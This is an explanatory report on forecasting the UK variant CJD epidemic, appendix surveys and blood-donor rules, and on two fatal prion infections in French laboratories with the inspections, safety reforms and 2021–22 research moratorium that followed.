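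A small example shows how little ten cases reveal. Suppose everyone catches the infection in the same year, everyone infected eventually falls ill, and incubation periods follow a bell curve. In the first scenario, 150 people are infected and the average incubation period is 10 years, with a standard deviation of 2 years. In the second, 66,000 people are infected and the average is 20 years, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The total number of cases grows like this:

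| Years after infection | 150 infected, 10-year average | 66,000 infected, 20-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 24 | 28 |
| 9 | 46 | 74 |
| 10 | 75 | 180 |
| 12 | 126 | about 870 |
| Final total | 150 | 66,000 |

After seven years the two epidemics look identical. The first ten patients fell ill unusually early, and they could be one in 15 of the people infected or one in 6,600. A year later the difference between the epidemics is still small enough to be due to chance. An observer can be fairly confident which epidemic is under way only after nine or ten years.

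Real forecasters had a harder task because people had been eating infected beef for a decade or more, and some of those infected would die of other causes before falling ill. If the average incubation period is longer than a human life, a huge number of people can be infected but few will develop the disease. *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic* (d'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith, 2001) found that the known cases were compatible with anything from a few hundred infections to several million. Even with several million infections, it estimated that at most several thousand people would develop the disease.

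So researchers could put an upper limit on deaths more easily than on infections. That reassured people who had eaten beef, but it was less helpful to hospitals and blood services, because someone who never falls ill might still infect others. Huillard d'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith (2003) warned in *The predictability of the epidemic of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease by back-calculation methods* that without a reliable test for silent infection, the number infected would stay uncertain for at least several more years, however few cases appeared.

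### The forecasts

In January 1997 the medical statistician Simon Cousens presented a forecast based on just 14 cases, as Leff reported for BioWorld. The Independent described an early forecast of probably 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, spread over perhaps 30 years. Peter Smith, a SEAC member who had worked on that forecast, said a clear picture might take up to four years to emerge. *Predictions of the incidence of new variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* (Dealler, 1998) reviewed the methods then in use and found predictions ranging from under 1,000 cases to over a million. Each method depended on its own assumptions, few of which were well established.

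FWi's *CJD toll likely to be lower* (2000) reported that Oxford scientists had calculated in January 2000 that there would be at most 14,000 cases if the rate did not rise for another year. Roy Anderson, then a professor at Oxford, gave a range that year of 63 to 136,000 deaths. The upper limits are compatible because the lower one depended on a condition that nobody could check yet. Anderson later told Prospect that his team had not known how infectious the material was or how long the incubation period lasted. "I think in a normal world we wouldn't have published," he said.

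A much narrower forecast appeared in 2001, with a central estimate of about 205 victims and a 95 per cent chance of no more than 403, according to innovations-report's *BSE’s epidemic proportions*. Cousens said he was surprised that anyone could be so certain. The researchers had narrowed the range by assuming that children under 15 were the most susceptible, and they put the incubation period at about 17 years. Their central estimate was close to the eventual 178, even though more recent models put the average incubation period, one of the main quantities behind the forecast, at about 12 years for most patients.

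Deaths in the UK peaked at 28 in 2000, then fell to 20 in 2001 and 17 in 2002. This decline narrowed the forecasts more than any discovery about prions did. The Oxford model's upper limit on future deaths fell from about 50,000, based on cases to the end of 2000, to 7,000 a year later and 540 a year after that. The last of these forecasts had a best estimate of 40 more deaths from eating beef. Since then, 57 people have died of the disease, three of them infected by blood transfusions. Adding early results from a survey of appendices raised the best estimate to 100 and the upper limit to 2,600, which made the forecast less accurate.

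Some of the most alarming figures were conditional. FWi's *CJD from sheep could kill thousands* reported that up to 150,000 people could die if BSE had entered the national sheep flock. Neil Ferguson, who led that research, said his team had not tried to estimate how likely this was. Nobody has found BSE in a commercial sheep flock.

The last large forecast was Garske and Ghani's *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (2010). It predicted 390 more cases, with a range of 84 to 3,000, and a possible second peak between 2020 and 2035. Most of the 390 would come from untraceable blood transfusions, because the model allowed for many infected donors without symptoms.

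The choice of data also made this forecast more pessimistic. A tonsil survey had found no positives in 85,000 samples with one test, and one positive in 10,000 of those samples with another. Garske and Ghani left these results out and used only the appendix survey, because SEAC had advised that it gave the more precautionary figure for managing risk. A pessimistic figure helps someone decide whether blood precautions are strong enough, but anyone who treats it as a best estimate will expect too many deaths.

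### The outcome and the gene

*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* reports 232 recognised cases worldwide, including 178 in the UK and 28 in France. The last known British patient died in 2016, and no new British case had appeared by September 2025.

Almost all the patients had the same genetic variant. People inherit one copy of the PrP gene from each parent, and each copy codes for either methionine (M) or valine (V) at position 129 of the protein chain. *The importance of ongoing international surveillance for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease* (Watson, Brandel and colleagues, 2021) gives the proportions in populations of European descent as about 40 per cent MM, 50 per cent MV and 10 per cent VV. If the gene made no difference, about 61 of the 153 British patients tested by the end of 2009 should have been MM, but 152 were. The other was a possible case with MV,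 not confirmed by post-mortem. The only confirmed MV patient was the one who died in 2016.

The other 60 per cent of the population may be resistant, or they may take longer to fall ill. Other prion diseases make the second possibility hard to dismiss. Some MV people developed kuru decades after the funeral feasts stopped, and one MV patient developed CJD 49 years after treatment with contaminated growth hormone.

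The 2025 model gave a 48 per cent chance of no further British cases and an average forecast of 2.7 more. Its worst plausible scenario was 65 more cases, with a peak in the 2030s. That scenario would have produced five or six cases between 2024 and 2026, but surveillance had found none well into that period.

When tested on past data, though, the model predicted too few cases. Fitted to cases up to 2006, it predicted about 7 over the following years, but there were 18. Fitted to cases up to 2010, it predicted 1.6, but there were 6. These errors are small in absolute terms. An incubation curve that allowed more very late cases raised the average forecast to 6.6.

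Doctors could also be missing cases. The confirmed MV patient's illness looked more like the common form of CJD than like variant CJD, and only a brain examination can confirm variant CJD. Two decades ago pathologists examined the brains of 70 to 80 per cent of people who died with suspected CJD, but they now examine fewer than 10 per cent. Surveillance would probably still detect a large second wave, though it might miss two or three unusual cases.

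### Looking for silent infection in appendices

In variant CJD, abnormal PrP builds up in the appendix and tonsils before it reaches the brain. Surgeons remove many appendices and hospitals store samples of them, so researchers could look for silent infection in tissue that already existed. They removed all identifying details and stained the samples for abnormal PrP. Gill, Spencer and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence in Britain of abnormal prion protein in human appendices*, report the results of three surveys:

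| Survey | Samples | Positive | Rate per million (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Removed 1995–1999, including some tonsils | 3 of 12,674 | 237 (49–692) |
| Second | Removed 2000–2012, patients born 1941–1985 | 16 of 32,441 | 493 (282–801) |
| Third, older samples | Removed 1962–1979 | 2 of 14,692 | 136 (16–492) |
| Third, younger patients | Born 1996 or later | 5 of 14,824 | 337 (110–787) |

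The widely quoted estimate that one person in 2,000 is infected comes from the second survey. In a population of 60 million, that would be 30,000 infected people, about 170 for every patient.

The third survey checked the other two by testing appendices that should have had little or no exposure to BSE, because surgeons removed them before 1980 or because the patients were born after the main food controls were in place. If BSE had caused the earlier positives, almost all these samples should have been negative. Instead, seven of the 29,516 samples were positive, or about one in 4,200. The difference between this rate and the second survey's could easily be due to chance.

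One explanation is that a small proportion of people have abnormal PrP in the appendix for reasons unrelated to BSE, and that it may never harm them. The figure of one in 2,000 would then overstate how many people were infected with BSE. The other explanation is that all the positives came from BSE, in which case people were exposed from the late 1970s to the late 1990s. The dates slightly support this, since both older positives came from operations between 1977 and 1979 and all five younger patients were born between 1996 and 2000. But this clustering could be chance.

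Among human prion diseases, pathologists have seen this kind of staining only in variant CJD, which favours BSE as the cause. But the rate among people born from 1996 onwards was about two thirds of the rate in the heavily exposed generation, far higher than one would expect if BSE was the cause and their exposure was negligible. Both explanations could be partly true. Subtracting the third survey's overall rate from the second's leaves about 256 per million, or roughly 15,000 people, but the samples are too small to rule out a difference of zero.

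Four of the seven positives in the third survey were MV, so whatever the stain detects also occurs outside the genetic group that has had nearly all the illness. Gill and colleagues conclude that perhaps none of the people who test positive in such surveys will develop symptoms. They also point out that the third survey casts doubt on the hospital practice of treating people born after 1996 as a low-risk group when choosing surgical instruments.

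Laboratory tests might show whether BSE caused the positive results. *Conservation of vCJD Strain Properties After Extraction and In Vitro Propagation* describes a way to recover variant CJD prions from preserved appendix tissue and multiply them without changing their strain. If the positive samples yielded the same strain, the evidence that BSE was the cause would be much stronger. A large survey in a country with no BSE would show whether there is a harmless background rate of positive results.

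### Blood transfusions and donor rules

Regulators in Britain and the United States acted to protect the blood supply before anyone had identified a case of variant CJD caused by a transfusion. *Insights into the Management of Emerging Infections* describes the evidence they had. Experiments had found prions in the blood of infected rodents, and variant CJD, unlike the common form, reached the tonsils and lymph nodes, much as the rodent disease did. The only reassuring evidence came from studies of common CJD, which had not linked it to transfusion. Officials decided that variant CJD was too different for those studies to be a good guide.

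British blood services began filtering white blood cells out of donated blood in 1998. The United States turned away donors who had spent time in countries with BSE. In 2003 British investigators identified the first case linked to a transfusion, and from 2004 people who had received transfusions could no longer give blood.

Three transfusion patients developed variant CJD, and two more showed evidence of infection without symptoms. All three who fell ill had received unfiltered red cells in the late 1990s, from donors who developed the disease within a couple of years of donating. The regulators had therefore been right about the route of infection and had acted about five years before the first proof.

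It is harder to tell how much their measures achieved. Garske and Ghani cite an estimate that filtering removes about 40 per cent of the infectivity in blood. But a single unit may contain several thousand infectious doses, so what remains could still infect a recipient. Nobody is known to have caught the disease from blood donated since filtering became universal in 1999. This may be because filtering works better than the estimate implies, or because fewer donors were about to fall ill as the epidemic faded.

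*New findings allay fears over large-scale epidemic of vCJD*, from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, reports a model in which the precautions cut the worst case from 900 future deaths to 300. When the model used only biologically plausible assumptions, the worst case was about 50 deaths. Garske and Ghani found that even without filtering or the donor ban, each infected person would infect fewer than 0.5 others on average, so the disease would have died out anyway. The measures may well have saved lives but probably did not prevent a self-sustaining epidemic.

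As the risk fell, the restrictions became harder to justify. Britain had banned the use of British plasma, the liquid part of blood, to make medicines, and patients who depend on antibodies from plasma faced shortages. It lifted the ban in 2023. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had also lifted its ban on donors who had lived in the UK or Europe in the 1980s and 1990s, citing updated risk assessments. The 2025 forecast supports keeping the filtering, which also makes transfusions safer in other ways.

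### Did precaution work, or was the alarm excessive?

*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* treats the low toll as a success for "prescient and aggressive risk mitigation". Others take it as proof that scientists and officials exaggerated, and *1 in 2000 Britons may carry 'mad cow' prion protein* (2013) notes that people who accuse health agencies of raising false alarms often cite BSE. According to Smith's *The epidemics of bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease*, the epidemic had cost the UK more than $6 billion by 2003, and some people might think the attention it received was out of proportion to its size.

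The death toll alone cannot show whether the controls worked, because there would also be few deaths if BSE rarely infected people. The years before the offal ban provide some evidence of how many people would have died without the controls. *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population* (Chen and Wang, 2014) uses estimates that people ate 42,809 cattle in the late stages of infection between 1980 and 1989, and 236,763 between 1990 and 1996.

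These figures give a rough upper limit on how many deaths the ban prevented. If it worked perfectly, all 174 deaths in the data from eating beef came from the first group of cattle, which is one death for every 246 animals. At that rate, the second group would have caused about 960 more deaths without the ban. The calculation assumes that the later cattle would have been as dangerous as the earlier ones and that few cases are still to come, but it suggests that the offal ban saved hundreds of people at most, rather than tens of thousands.

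Researchers disagree about where the true figure lies in that range. Garske and Ghani assume that human exposure peaked in 1989 and then fell because of the ban. Chen and Wang estimate that an infected carcass contributed about 32 grams of high-risk tissue to food before the ban and about 30 grams afterwards, because most of it came from clusters of nerve cells beside the spine that still ended up in recovered meat. If they are right, exposure rose about fivefold in the 1990s and the ban made little difference.

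Patients' dates of birth could help decide between these accounts. Forty of the 174 were born in the 1980s, and none between 1990 and 1996. That fits a sharp fall in exposure after 1989, but age could also explain it. People born between 1990 and 1996 were at most six when the stricter controls of 1996 arrived, and teenagers and young adults seem to have been the most susceptible. A fairer test would compare people who were the same age before and after the ban, such as 15-year-olds in 1985 and in 1993, but with so few patients, even that might not give a clear answer.

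The feed ban is easier to defend. Without it, the cattle epidemic would have kept growing, and the calculation above gives no upper limit on how many people might then have died. The ban may have saved more human lives than any other control, but it was worth imposing just to protect cattle, so it did not depend on a forecast of human deaths.

BSE turned out to be hard for people to catch, as those who think the alarm was excessive point out. Chen and Wang estimate that about 5 million people alive in 2013 had eaten infected material. According to Will, the species barrier between cattle and humans is the likely reason so few fell ill. But scientists inferred this largely from the low number of cases, so nobody could have relied on it in 1996.

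The spending after 1996 is the hardest to justify by the number of deaths it prevented. At the round figure of £1 million a life used earlier, the £4.2 billion the agriculture departments expected to spend by 2001 would have had to prevent 4,200 deaths, more than four times the most the offal ban could have prevented. But the forecasts ministers saw in those years went well above 4,200 deaths, and no one could yet tell them whether the high or low figures were right.

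## Protecting the people who study the agent

In 1996 nobody knew how much infected tissue would infect a person, and scientists studying such questions had to handle far more of the agent than anyone would eat in a meal. France built up its prion research quickly during the BSE crisis, and in 2020 it had nine teams with about 120 researchers, technicians and animal handlers. Two people who had worked in French prion laboratories died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, one in 2019 and one in 2021.

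### Émilie Jaumain

In May 2010 Émilie Jaumain, a 24-year-old technician, was working in a prion laboratory at Jouy-en-Josas, near Paris, that belonged to the national agricultural research institute, now called INRAE. According to Gizmodo, she was using curved forceps to handle frozen brain samples from mice that were genetically engineered to make human PrP and carried a sheep-adapted form of BSE. The forceps slipped, pierced two pairs of latex gloves and drew blood from her thumb.

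Live Science's *Lab tech develops fatal brain condition after accident with 'mad cow disease'* describes what followed. In November 2017, seven and a half years after the accident, she felt a burning pain in her neck and right shoulder, which later spread down her right side. A year later, her spinal fluid still looked normal. By January 2019 she was depressed and anxious and had memory problems and visual hallucinations. In March her blood and spinal fluid tested positive for variant CJD, and she died in June.

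Her doctors described the case in *Variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob Disease Diagnosed 7.5 Years after Occupational Exposure* (Brandel, Vlaicu and colleagues, 2020). They thought it unlikely that she had caught the disease from beef, although she was born around the start of the cattle epidemic. People infected by food took about ten years on average to fall ill, and the last such patient in France had died by 2014. Her incubation period was close to those of the three British transfusion patients, and animal experiments had shown that prions injected into the skin can cause infection.

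A rough calculation supports the doctors. *Prospective 25-year surveillance of prion diseases in France, 1992 to 2016* (Denouel, Brandel and colleagues, 2023) reports 27 cases of variant CJD. Suppose food was still causing one French case a year when Jaumain fell ill, and 1,000 people in the country had ever worked with prions. In a population of 65 million, the chance that the year's case would be one of those 1,000 people is 1 in 65,000. Over ten years it is about 1 in 6,500. Young adults seem to have been more susceptible than older people, which might raise the odds severalfold, but a prion worker catching the disease from food would still be a remarkable coincidence.

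In *Mission d'expertise de la sécurité dans les laboratoires de recherche*, the report of the first of two official inspections, Bonneau, Lapôtre and colleagues (2020) were more cautious. They wrote that nobody could definitively establish the source of her infection. They knew of no proven case anywhere of a person catching CJD at work, though they mentioned an Italian who had died of variant CJD in 2016 after working with infected tissue.

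### The second case, in Toulouse

In the summer of 2021 doctors diagnosed a probable prion disease in Pierrette Costes, a retired technician. She had spent about ten years preparing tissue for the microscope in a prion team that INRAE ran jointly with the veterinary school in Toulouse. Her employers searched their accident reports and found nothing that could explain the infection. Five research organisations then suspended all their prion work, and two ministries ordered a second inspection, which was unfinished when Costes died.

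*Deuxième mission d'expertise de la sécurité dans les laboratoires de recherche* (Chabanet, Kallenbach and Villarroya-Girard, 2022) reports that a fuller search found two cuts recorded in the veterinary school's own safety registers. In September 2004 Costes cut herself on a blade while working with tissue from sheep with scrapie. In April 2005 she cut herself on the blade of a microtome, a machine that shaves tissue set in wax into very thin slices. The laboratory changed this blade only when it was blunt, and the blade may have sliced a BSE sample the day before.

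The inspectors thought a cut was the probable cause. Sixteen years is a long incubation period, but in animals a smaller dose takes longer to cause disease, and the route of infection also matters. They could not be sure that the 2005 cut was responsible. Costes had processed nearly 67,500 samples, more than 5,000 of them in the higher danger class. A colleague remembered another cut, after which Costes held her finger in bleach for half an hour. That was the procedure for infectious material, so she presumably thought the tissue could infect people. No record of that accident has been found.

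Colleagues told the inspectors that cuts were extremely common in this kind of work. Yet the registers list only two for her, within eight months early in her time at the microtome, and none in the following ten years. At that early rate, she would have had about 30 more over those ten years. A beginner probably cuts herself more often than an experienced technician, but it is hard to believe the true number fell to zero. Several witnesses said the team did not usually report accidents.

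This also explains why the first inspection was so reassuring. Bonneau and colleagues described the number of accidents as very low. They had heard of five people, including Jaumain, who had pricked or cut themselves with contaminated equipment, and another seven whose injuries involved no infected material. But they interviewed people still working in the laboratories, and for INRAE's two teams they read the registers only from 2010 onwards. Costes had retired in 2015, and her cuts had been recorded five years before the period they checked. The inspectors warned that their count was incomplete.

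### How the laboratories managed the danger

In Toulouse, a few people around the team leader made decisions about both research and safety. Chabanet and colleagues saw a possible conflict of interest between advancing the research and protecting the staff. Witnesses described an intense pace of work and said nobody had explained the purpose of their tasks. Some former staff said they left partly because of disputes over safety. The inspectors were not investigating who was to blame, and accounts differed on how managers had responded to safety concerns.

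It was also unclear which institution was responsible. INRAE and the veterinary school each employed some of the staff, and the school owned the building. As early as 2008, a safety inspector had warned that the two institutions' duties were not clearly divided and that the joint teams did not maintain their equipment very rigorously.

The protective equipment improved slowly. Costes cut up tissue on an open bench and never wore cut-resistant gloves, which the team had considered too cumbersome. The team introduced the gloves at the end of 2020, after Jaumain's death. They are not a complete solution. Someone in the team has since cut themselves on a microtome while following the new procedure, though the blade was clean.

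Pathologists who handle human tissue are also advised to soak samples in formic acid before slicing them, which greatly reduces infectivity. The inspectors found that a laboratory in Turin did this with every sample meant for the microscope, but the sample Costes was slicing in April 2005 had not been treated. Formic acid can alter the fine structure of the tissue and may leave some infectivity behind, so a researcher might have a reason to avoid it. The inspectors recommended making the treatment the rule and requiring anyone who skipped it to justify the decision.

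Medical follow-up was poor in many of the nine teams. Bonneau and colleagues found that some sites had gone for years without an occupational doctor. Some doctors did not know that their patients worked with prions, and one had to go "door to door" to find out. French law required employers to certify exposure to chemicals that cause cancer, but not exposure to infectious agents. Staff feared that if they fell ill decades later, nobody could connect the disease with their work.

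Laboratories also disagreed about what to do after a cut. They used bleach at different strengths and for different lengths of time, and they differed on whether to let the wound bleed. Of the countries Chabanet and colleagues looked at, only France did not advise letting it bleed. The French advice apparently came from a health ministry circular written mainly with HIV in mind. Nobody had shown that any first aid prevents prion infection.

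### Could prions spread through the air?

French and European rules put prions in the third of four risk groups, except for scrapie, which is in the second. An asterisk beside the entry means the agent does not normally spread through the air, so a laboratory may leave out some level 3 precautions if its risk assessment allows. Regulators made this classification in the 1990s, and it fitted what scientists then knew about natural prion infections in animals and people.

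Some laboratories then began using PMCA, a seed-amplification test that repeatedly breaks up growing clumps of misfolded PrP with ultrasound, so that the number of prions rises exponentially. This lets researchers detect tiny amounts of prion, but it also produces a great deal of infectious material. Ultrasound, high-speed centrifuges and machines that grind tissue can all throw fine droplets into the air. Chabanet and colleagues concluded that airborne infection in laboratories, which had seemed extremely improbable 30 years earlier, had probably become possible.

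The evidence for airborne infection is limited. Bonneau and colleagues mention a few experiments in which animals became infected after breathing in very high doses as a mist, and only a few of the researchers they interviewed thought droplets were a real danger. No person is known to have caught a prion disease this way. PMCA came into use while Costes was still working, and the team did not do it in a cabinet, but she reportedly did not work in the same room. The inspectors kept the airborne route as a possible explanation because nobody had measured how much contamination PMCA machines spread.

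French team leaders had agreed in 2019, after Jaumain's infection, that someone needed to make that measurement for PMCA, but two years later they had no shared results. The inspectors recommended removing the asterisk and doing all prion research under full level 3 conditions. Several researchers objected that careful people can work safely in a level 2 room and that no room makes careless work safe. The inspectors agreed that good practice matters, but they had noticed that staff follow procedures more strictly in a level 3 laboratory.

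### What INRAE acknowledged, and the courts

In March 2022 INRAE's board voted unanimously to recognise a link between the two women's disease and accidents at work with contaminated equipment, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The institute's head said he wanted to accept, as their employer, that the infections were probably occupational. This made compensation possible for the families. The lawyer for Jaumain's relatives said INRAE had claimed the opposite for two and a half years.

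Her family had filed a complaint for manslaughter in 2019. They alleged that she had received no training in the risk, should have had cut-resistant gloves, and did not begin decontamination until about 20 minutes after the accident. The criminal inquiry was still open in May 2025, according to a parliamentary question by the MP Loïc Prud'homme (*Sécurité des personnels exposés aux prions dans les laboratoires de l'INRAE*). No court had ruled on these allegations.

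### The British guidance of 2021

The deaths prompted Britain's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens to revise its advice. *Safe laboratory management of prions and proteopathic seeds* (Mead and Evans, 2021) summarises the changes. Brain tissue and concentrated research samples belong in specialised laboratories with strict rules. Blood and spinal fluid from patients who may have CJD contain few or no prions, and an ordinary diagnostic laboratory can test them if it follows good general practice. Some laboratories had complained that the old guidance was unclear or out of proportion to the risk, so the committee was trying to correct excessive caution as well as prevent infections.

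The guidance advises laboratories to train staff, record accidental exposures, work in safety cabinets and take special care with sharp objects. Chabanet and colleagues add that it calls for a separate risk assessment each time someone plans to use a sharp instrument, and for level 3 containment when nobody yet knows how a prion behaves. After a cut, staff should encourage gentle bleeding under warm soapy water. They should not scrub or disinfect the wound, because this could damage the tissue and interfere with the body's defences. This advice contradicts the French practice of soaking a cut finger in bleach.

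The committee also considered other proteins that misfold and spread, such as amyloid beta, which builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Some people had received amyloid beta in growth hormone or dura mater from cadavers, and in some of them it damaged blood vessels in the brain and caused fatal bleeding many years later. No laboratory worker is known to have caught such a disease. But researchers had begun routinely concentrating and injecting these proteins only in the previous decade, so any infections might not have caused symptoms yet. The committee therefore recommended level 2 containment for concentrated samples and left the rules for handling ordinary patient tissue unchanged.

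This measure is precautionary in the sense used earlier, and it is fairly inexpensive because many biology laboratories already work at level 2. In France, eight of the nine prion teams were handling such proteins in 2020, and no rule specifically covered these proteins.

### Two escapes of well-understood agents

Even a well-understood agent can escape the laboratory. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox in the summer of 1978 and died that September, the last person known to have died of the disease. She worked on the floor above a laboratory where Henry Bedson's team studied the virus.

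The official inquiry, led by the bacteriologist Reginald Shooter, found that she had caught a strain the laboratory was handling in late July. Its members thought the virus had most likely travelled up a service duct, though they could not rule out contact with a person or a contaminated object. A court later acquitted the university of a safety offence, and experts still dispute how the virus reached her.

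Doctors knew how smallpox spread and had an excellent vaccine, but Parker's last vaccination had been too long ago to protect her. Inspectors from the World Health Organization had told Bedson that his facilities did not meet the organisation's standards. The Shooter inquiry found that some of his staff had no special training. It also found that he had told the organisation his work with the virus was declining, when it had increased substantially as he tried to finish before the laboratory closed.

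In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms in Surrey, a few miles from Pirbright. The Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine manufacturer Merial shared a site there, and both were working with the strain responsible, which dated from a 1967 outbreak. The Health and Safety Executive concluded that live virus had probably leaked from the site's old drains during heavy rain, and that construction vehicles had probably carried contaminated soil onto a road near the first infected farm.

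The drains were part of the containment system because waste water could contain live virus until it reached the final treatment tank. In a separate review, the microbiologist Brian Spratt reported that people had worried about the pipes for several years. The institute, Merial and the environment department had discussed replacing them, but nobody had provided the money. The department licensed the site and was also a major customer of the institute, so its roles could conflict, as the agriculture ministry's could during the BSE epidemic.

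The table separates what people did not know in each of the four cases from the precautions they could have taken with the knowledge they had:

| Case | What nobody knew about the agent | Known precautions that were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Jouy-en-Josas, 2010 | How small a dose through the skin can infect a person; whether any first aid works | Cut-resistant gloves; according to the family, training and prompt decontamination |
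| Toulouse, probably 2005 | The same, and whether new techniques could spread prions through the air | Formic acid treatment, a fresh blade after BSE samples, cut-resistant gloves |
| Birmingham, 1978 | Little that mattered, though the route out of the laboratory is still disputed | Adequate containment, trained staff, recent vaccination, accurate reports to inspectors |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Little that mattered | Sound drains, and a clear decision about who would pay for them |

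Long before 2005, researchers routinely infected animals by injection, so a cut was the obvious danger to staff. They could know that a blade goes through latex gloves without understanding how prions misfold. If the inspectors are right about how Costes caught the disease, better precautions against cuts could have prevented both French infections.

However, Bonneau and colleagues found that the French laboratories broadly complied with the regulations, which left most of the detail to each laboratory's own risk assessment. Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories had official instructions on prions, but research laboratories did not. The people assessing the risk also had little reason to feel alarmed, because they knew of no colleague who had ever caught the disease. But with incubation periods of a decade or more, the lack of known cases was weak evidence of safety, as the absence of human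 BSE cases had been in 1990.

Ignorance of the agent mattered most after the accident. Parker fell ill within weeks, and investigators could check which strains the laboratory had been using. The Health and Safety Executive published its final report on Pirbright about five weeks after vets confirmed the first case. In Toulouse, investigators had to reconstruct a working day from 16 years earlier, and any colleagues who had made the same mistake in the meantime might already be infected.

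### Practices the evidence supports

The French cases are a strong argument for reporting every minor injury, even if nothing can be done for the injured person. The first inspectors knew of five contaminated injuries, one of which led to a death. If those were the only ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk of dying from such an injury is 0.5 to 72 per cent. If there were hundreds of others that nobody reported, the risk is probably much lower. Some of the five may also have involved prions that cannot infect people, or the victims may still be incubating the disease. Only a complete list of injuries, with the material involved in each, could narrow the range. Reports also show which tasks cause most of the cuts, and a laboratory can act on that within weeks.

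Exposure records have to last longer than most jobs. Chabanet and colleagues recommended that each worker have a personal "passport" listing their training, medical visits and exposure to prions, with the exposure data following them for life. This record would help a family prove where an infection came from and help investigators find other people who had done the same work.

Deciding what to do about former staff is harder. Contacting them might let them seek advice, but it would also tell them about a small risk of an incurable disease that no test can reliably rule out. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Recherche sur les prions*, the research ministry asked the national ethics committee, which did not favour systematic follow-up of former staff. Chabanet and colleagues had suggested offering follow-up at least to those who came forward themselves.

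Evidence for making safety staff independent of research management comes mainly from comparing laboratories. At three other French institutions the inspectors visited, the person responsible for safety did not answer to the team leader on those matters. All three had given up some techniques or experiments because they judged the danger greater than the likely gain in knowledge. The inspectors found nothing equivalent in the Toulouse team. The comparison shows that independent safety staff can change what a laboratory does, but two infections among so few teams are not enough to show that such staff reduce infections.

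One objection is that an outsider may not understand the work well enough to spot its dangers. Bonneau and colleagues saw advantages in safety officers who came from the research team itself. Two of the three institutions had combined inside knowledge with independence by appointing a former doctoral student of the team who no longer took orders on safety from its leader. According to Prud'homme, INRAE had still not separated the two lines of responsibility by May 2025. Staff representatives had complained in 2023 that the ministry's follow-up did not meet all the inspectors' recommendations (FS-SSCT MESR, *Avis votés lors de la réunion plénière de la Formation Spécialisée*, 2023).

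A laboratory also needs to review its precautions whenever the work changes. Bedson's workload grew without the inspectors knowing, and prion teams adopted PMCA before anyone had measured what it released into the room. Chabanet and colleagues wanted a local committee of researchers, technicians, animal handlers and safety staff to examine each new protocol, and a national committee to assess a new technique before other teams adopted it. They were especially concerned about experiments that pass prions from one species to another, because these can produce strains that behave unpredictably. Britain already advised level 3 containment for uncharacterised prions, and Chabanet and colleagues thought the same caution should apply to any prions that researchers create.

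## Stopping research and deciding when to restart it

While the inspectors were writing those recommendations, French public laboratories had stopped all research on prions. Scientists and governments have halted other work for similar reasons. Molecular biologists did so in 1974, the US government withdrew funding from experiments on dangerous pathogens in 2014 and again in 2025, and the AI company OpenAI paused some of its own research twice in 2026. Each time, someone had to decide what to stop and then when it was safe enough to start again, and the second decision has usually been harder.

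### The French moratorium of 2021

On 27 July 2021 the heads of five public research bodies suspended all their experiments on prion diseases for three months, with the research ministry's agreement. They did so because of Pierrette Costes's diagnosis, which nobody could yet explain. According to INRAE's *Suspension provisoire des travaux sur les prions dans les laboratoires de recherche*, the pause was meant to let them investigate whether her illness came from her work and change their safety measures if necessary. The announcement contains no condition for restarting.

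The three-month moratorium was unlikely to be long enough, because the ministries did not order the inspection that would propose restart conditions until 27 September. In late October, staff representatives were still asking what those conditions would be, according to FSU (2021), a federation of education unions. On 27 October, the day the three months ended, Ministère de l'Agriculture's *Prolongation du moratoire sur les travaux de recherche et d'expérimentation* (2021) announced an extension to the end of the year so that the inspectors could finish.

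The conditions appeared on 26 January 2022, six months into the pause. Ministère de l'Agriculture's *L'IGÉSR et le CGAAER précisent les conditions de sortie du moratoire* (2022) reports that the five bodies accepted them and that each laboratory would restart separately. Chabanet and colleagues wanted the following in place first:

- a complete list of the teams working on prions, since the first inspection's list might have missed groups that mainly studied related proteins
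- a shared guide to good practice, with a checklist for auditors
- a record of each worker's exposure in their personnel file, until the proposed "passports" were ready
- separate lines of authority for safety and research, as far up each institution as possible
- a review of every current experiment by a local safety committee
- an occupational doctor who had taken a course on prions, or had a place on one within two months

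A safety officer and one or two technical experts would then compare each laboratory with the guide. The laboratory would have to justify any difference or correct it by a set date. The local staff safety committee would give its opinion, and the head of the research body would decide. Finally, the whole team would attend a reopening meeting led by someone senior from the institution.

From 23 to 25 May 2022, auditors visited INRAE's laboratory at Jouy-en-Josas, where Émilie Jaumain had worked, and found that it complied. INRAE's *Reprise partielle des travaux de recherche relatifs aux maladies à prions* (2022) announced that research there would resume on 1 September, just over 13 months after it had stopped. The Toulouse laboratory was due to be audited that month, and it had also restarted research by May 2023.

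The inspectors learned a good deal during the pause from old registers, interviews and visits to other laboratories. They could have learned very little by simply waiting, because the 13-month pause was only about a seventh as long as Jaumain's incubation period.

The pause also led INRAE, CEA, Inserm, ANSES and CNRS to write their *Guide de bonnes pratiques de prévention pour les travaux de recherche* (2022), which had reached version 20 by 18 February 2022. The first inspection had recommended a guide in 2020, but Emilys, an association founded after Jaumain's death, wrote to ministers in 2023 that nothing had come of the recommendation until the moratorium.

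Staff representatives complained that the guide lacked a formal risk assessment for each job, according to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du comité d'hygiène, de sécurité* (2022). They also wanted the guide to state plainly that a team must abandon a project if it cannot control the danger to staff.

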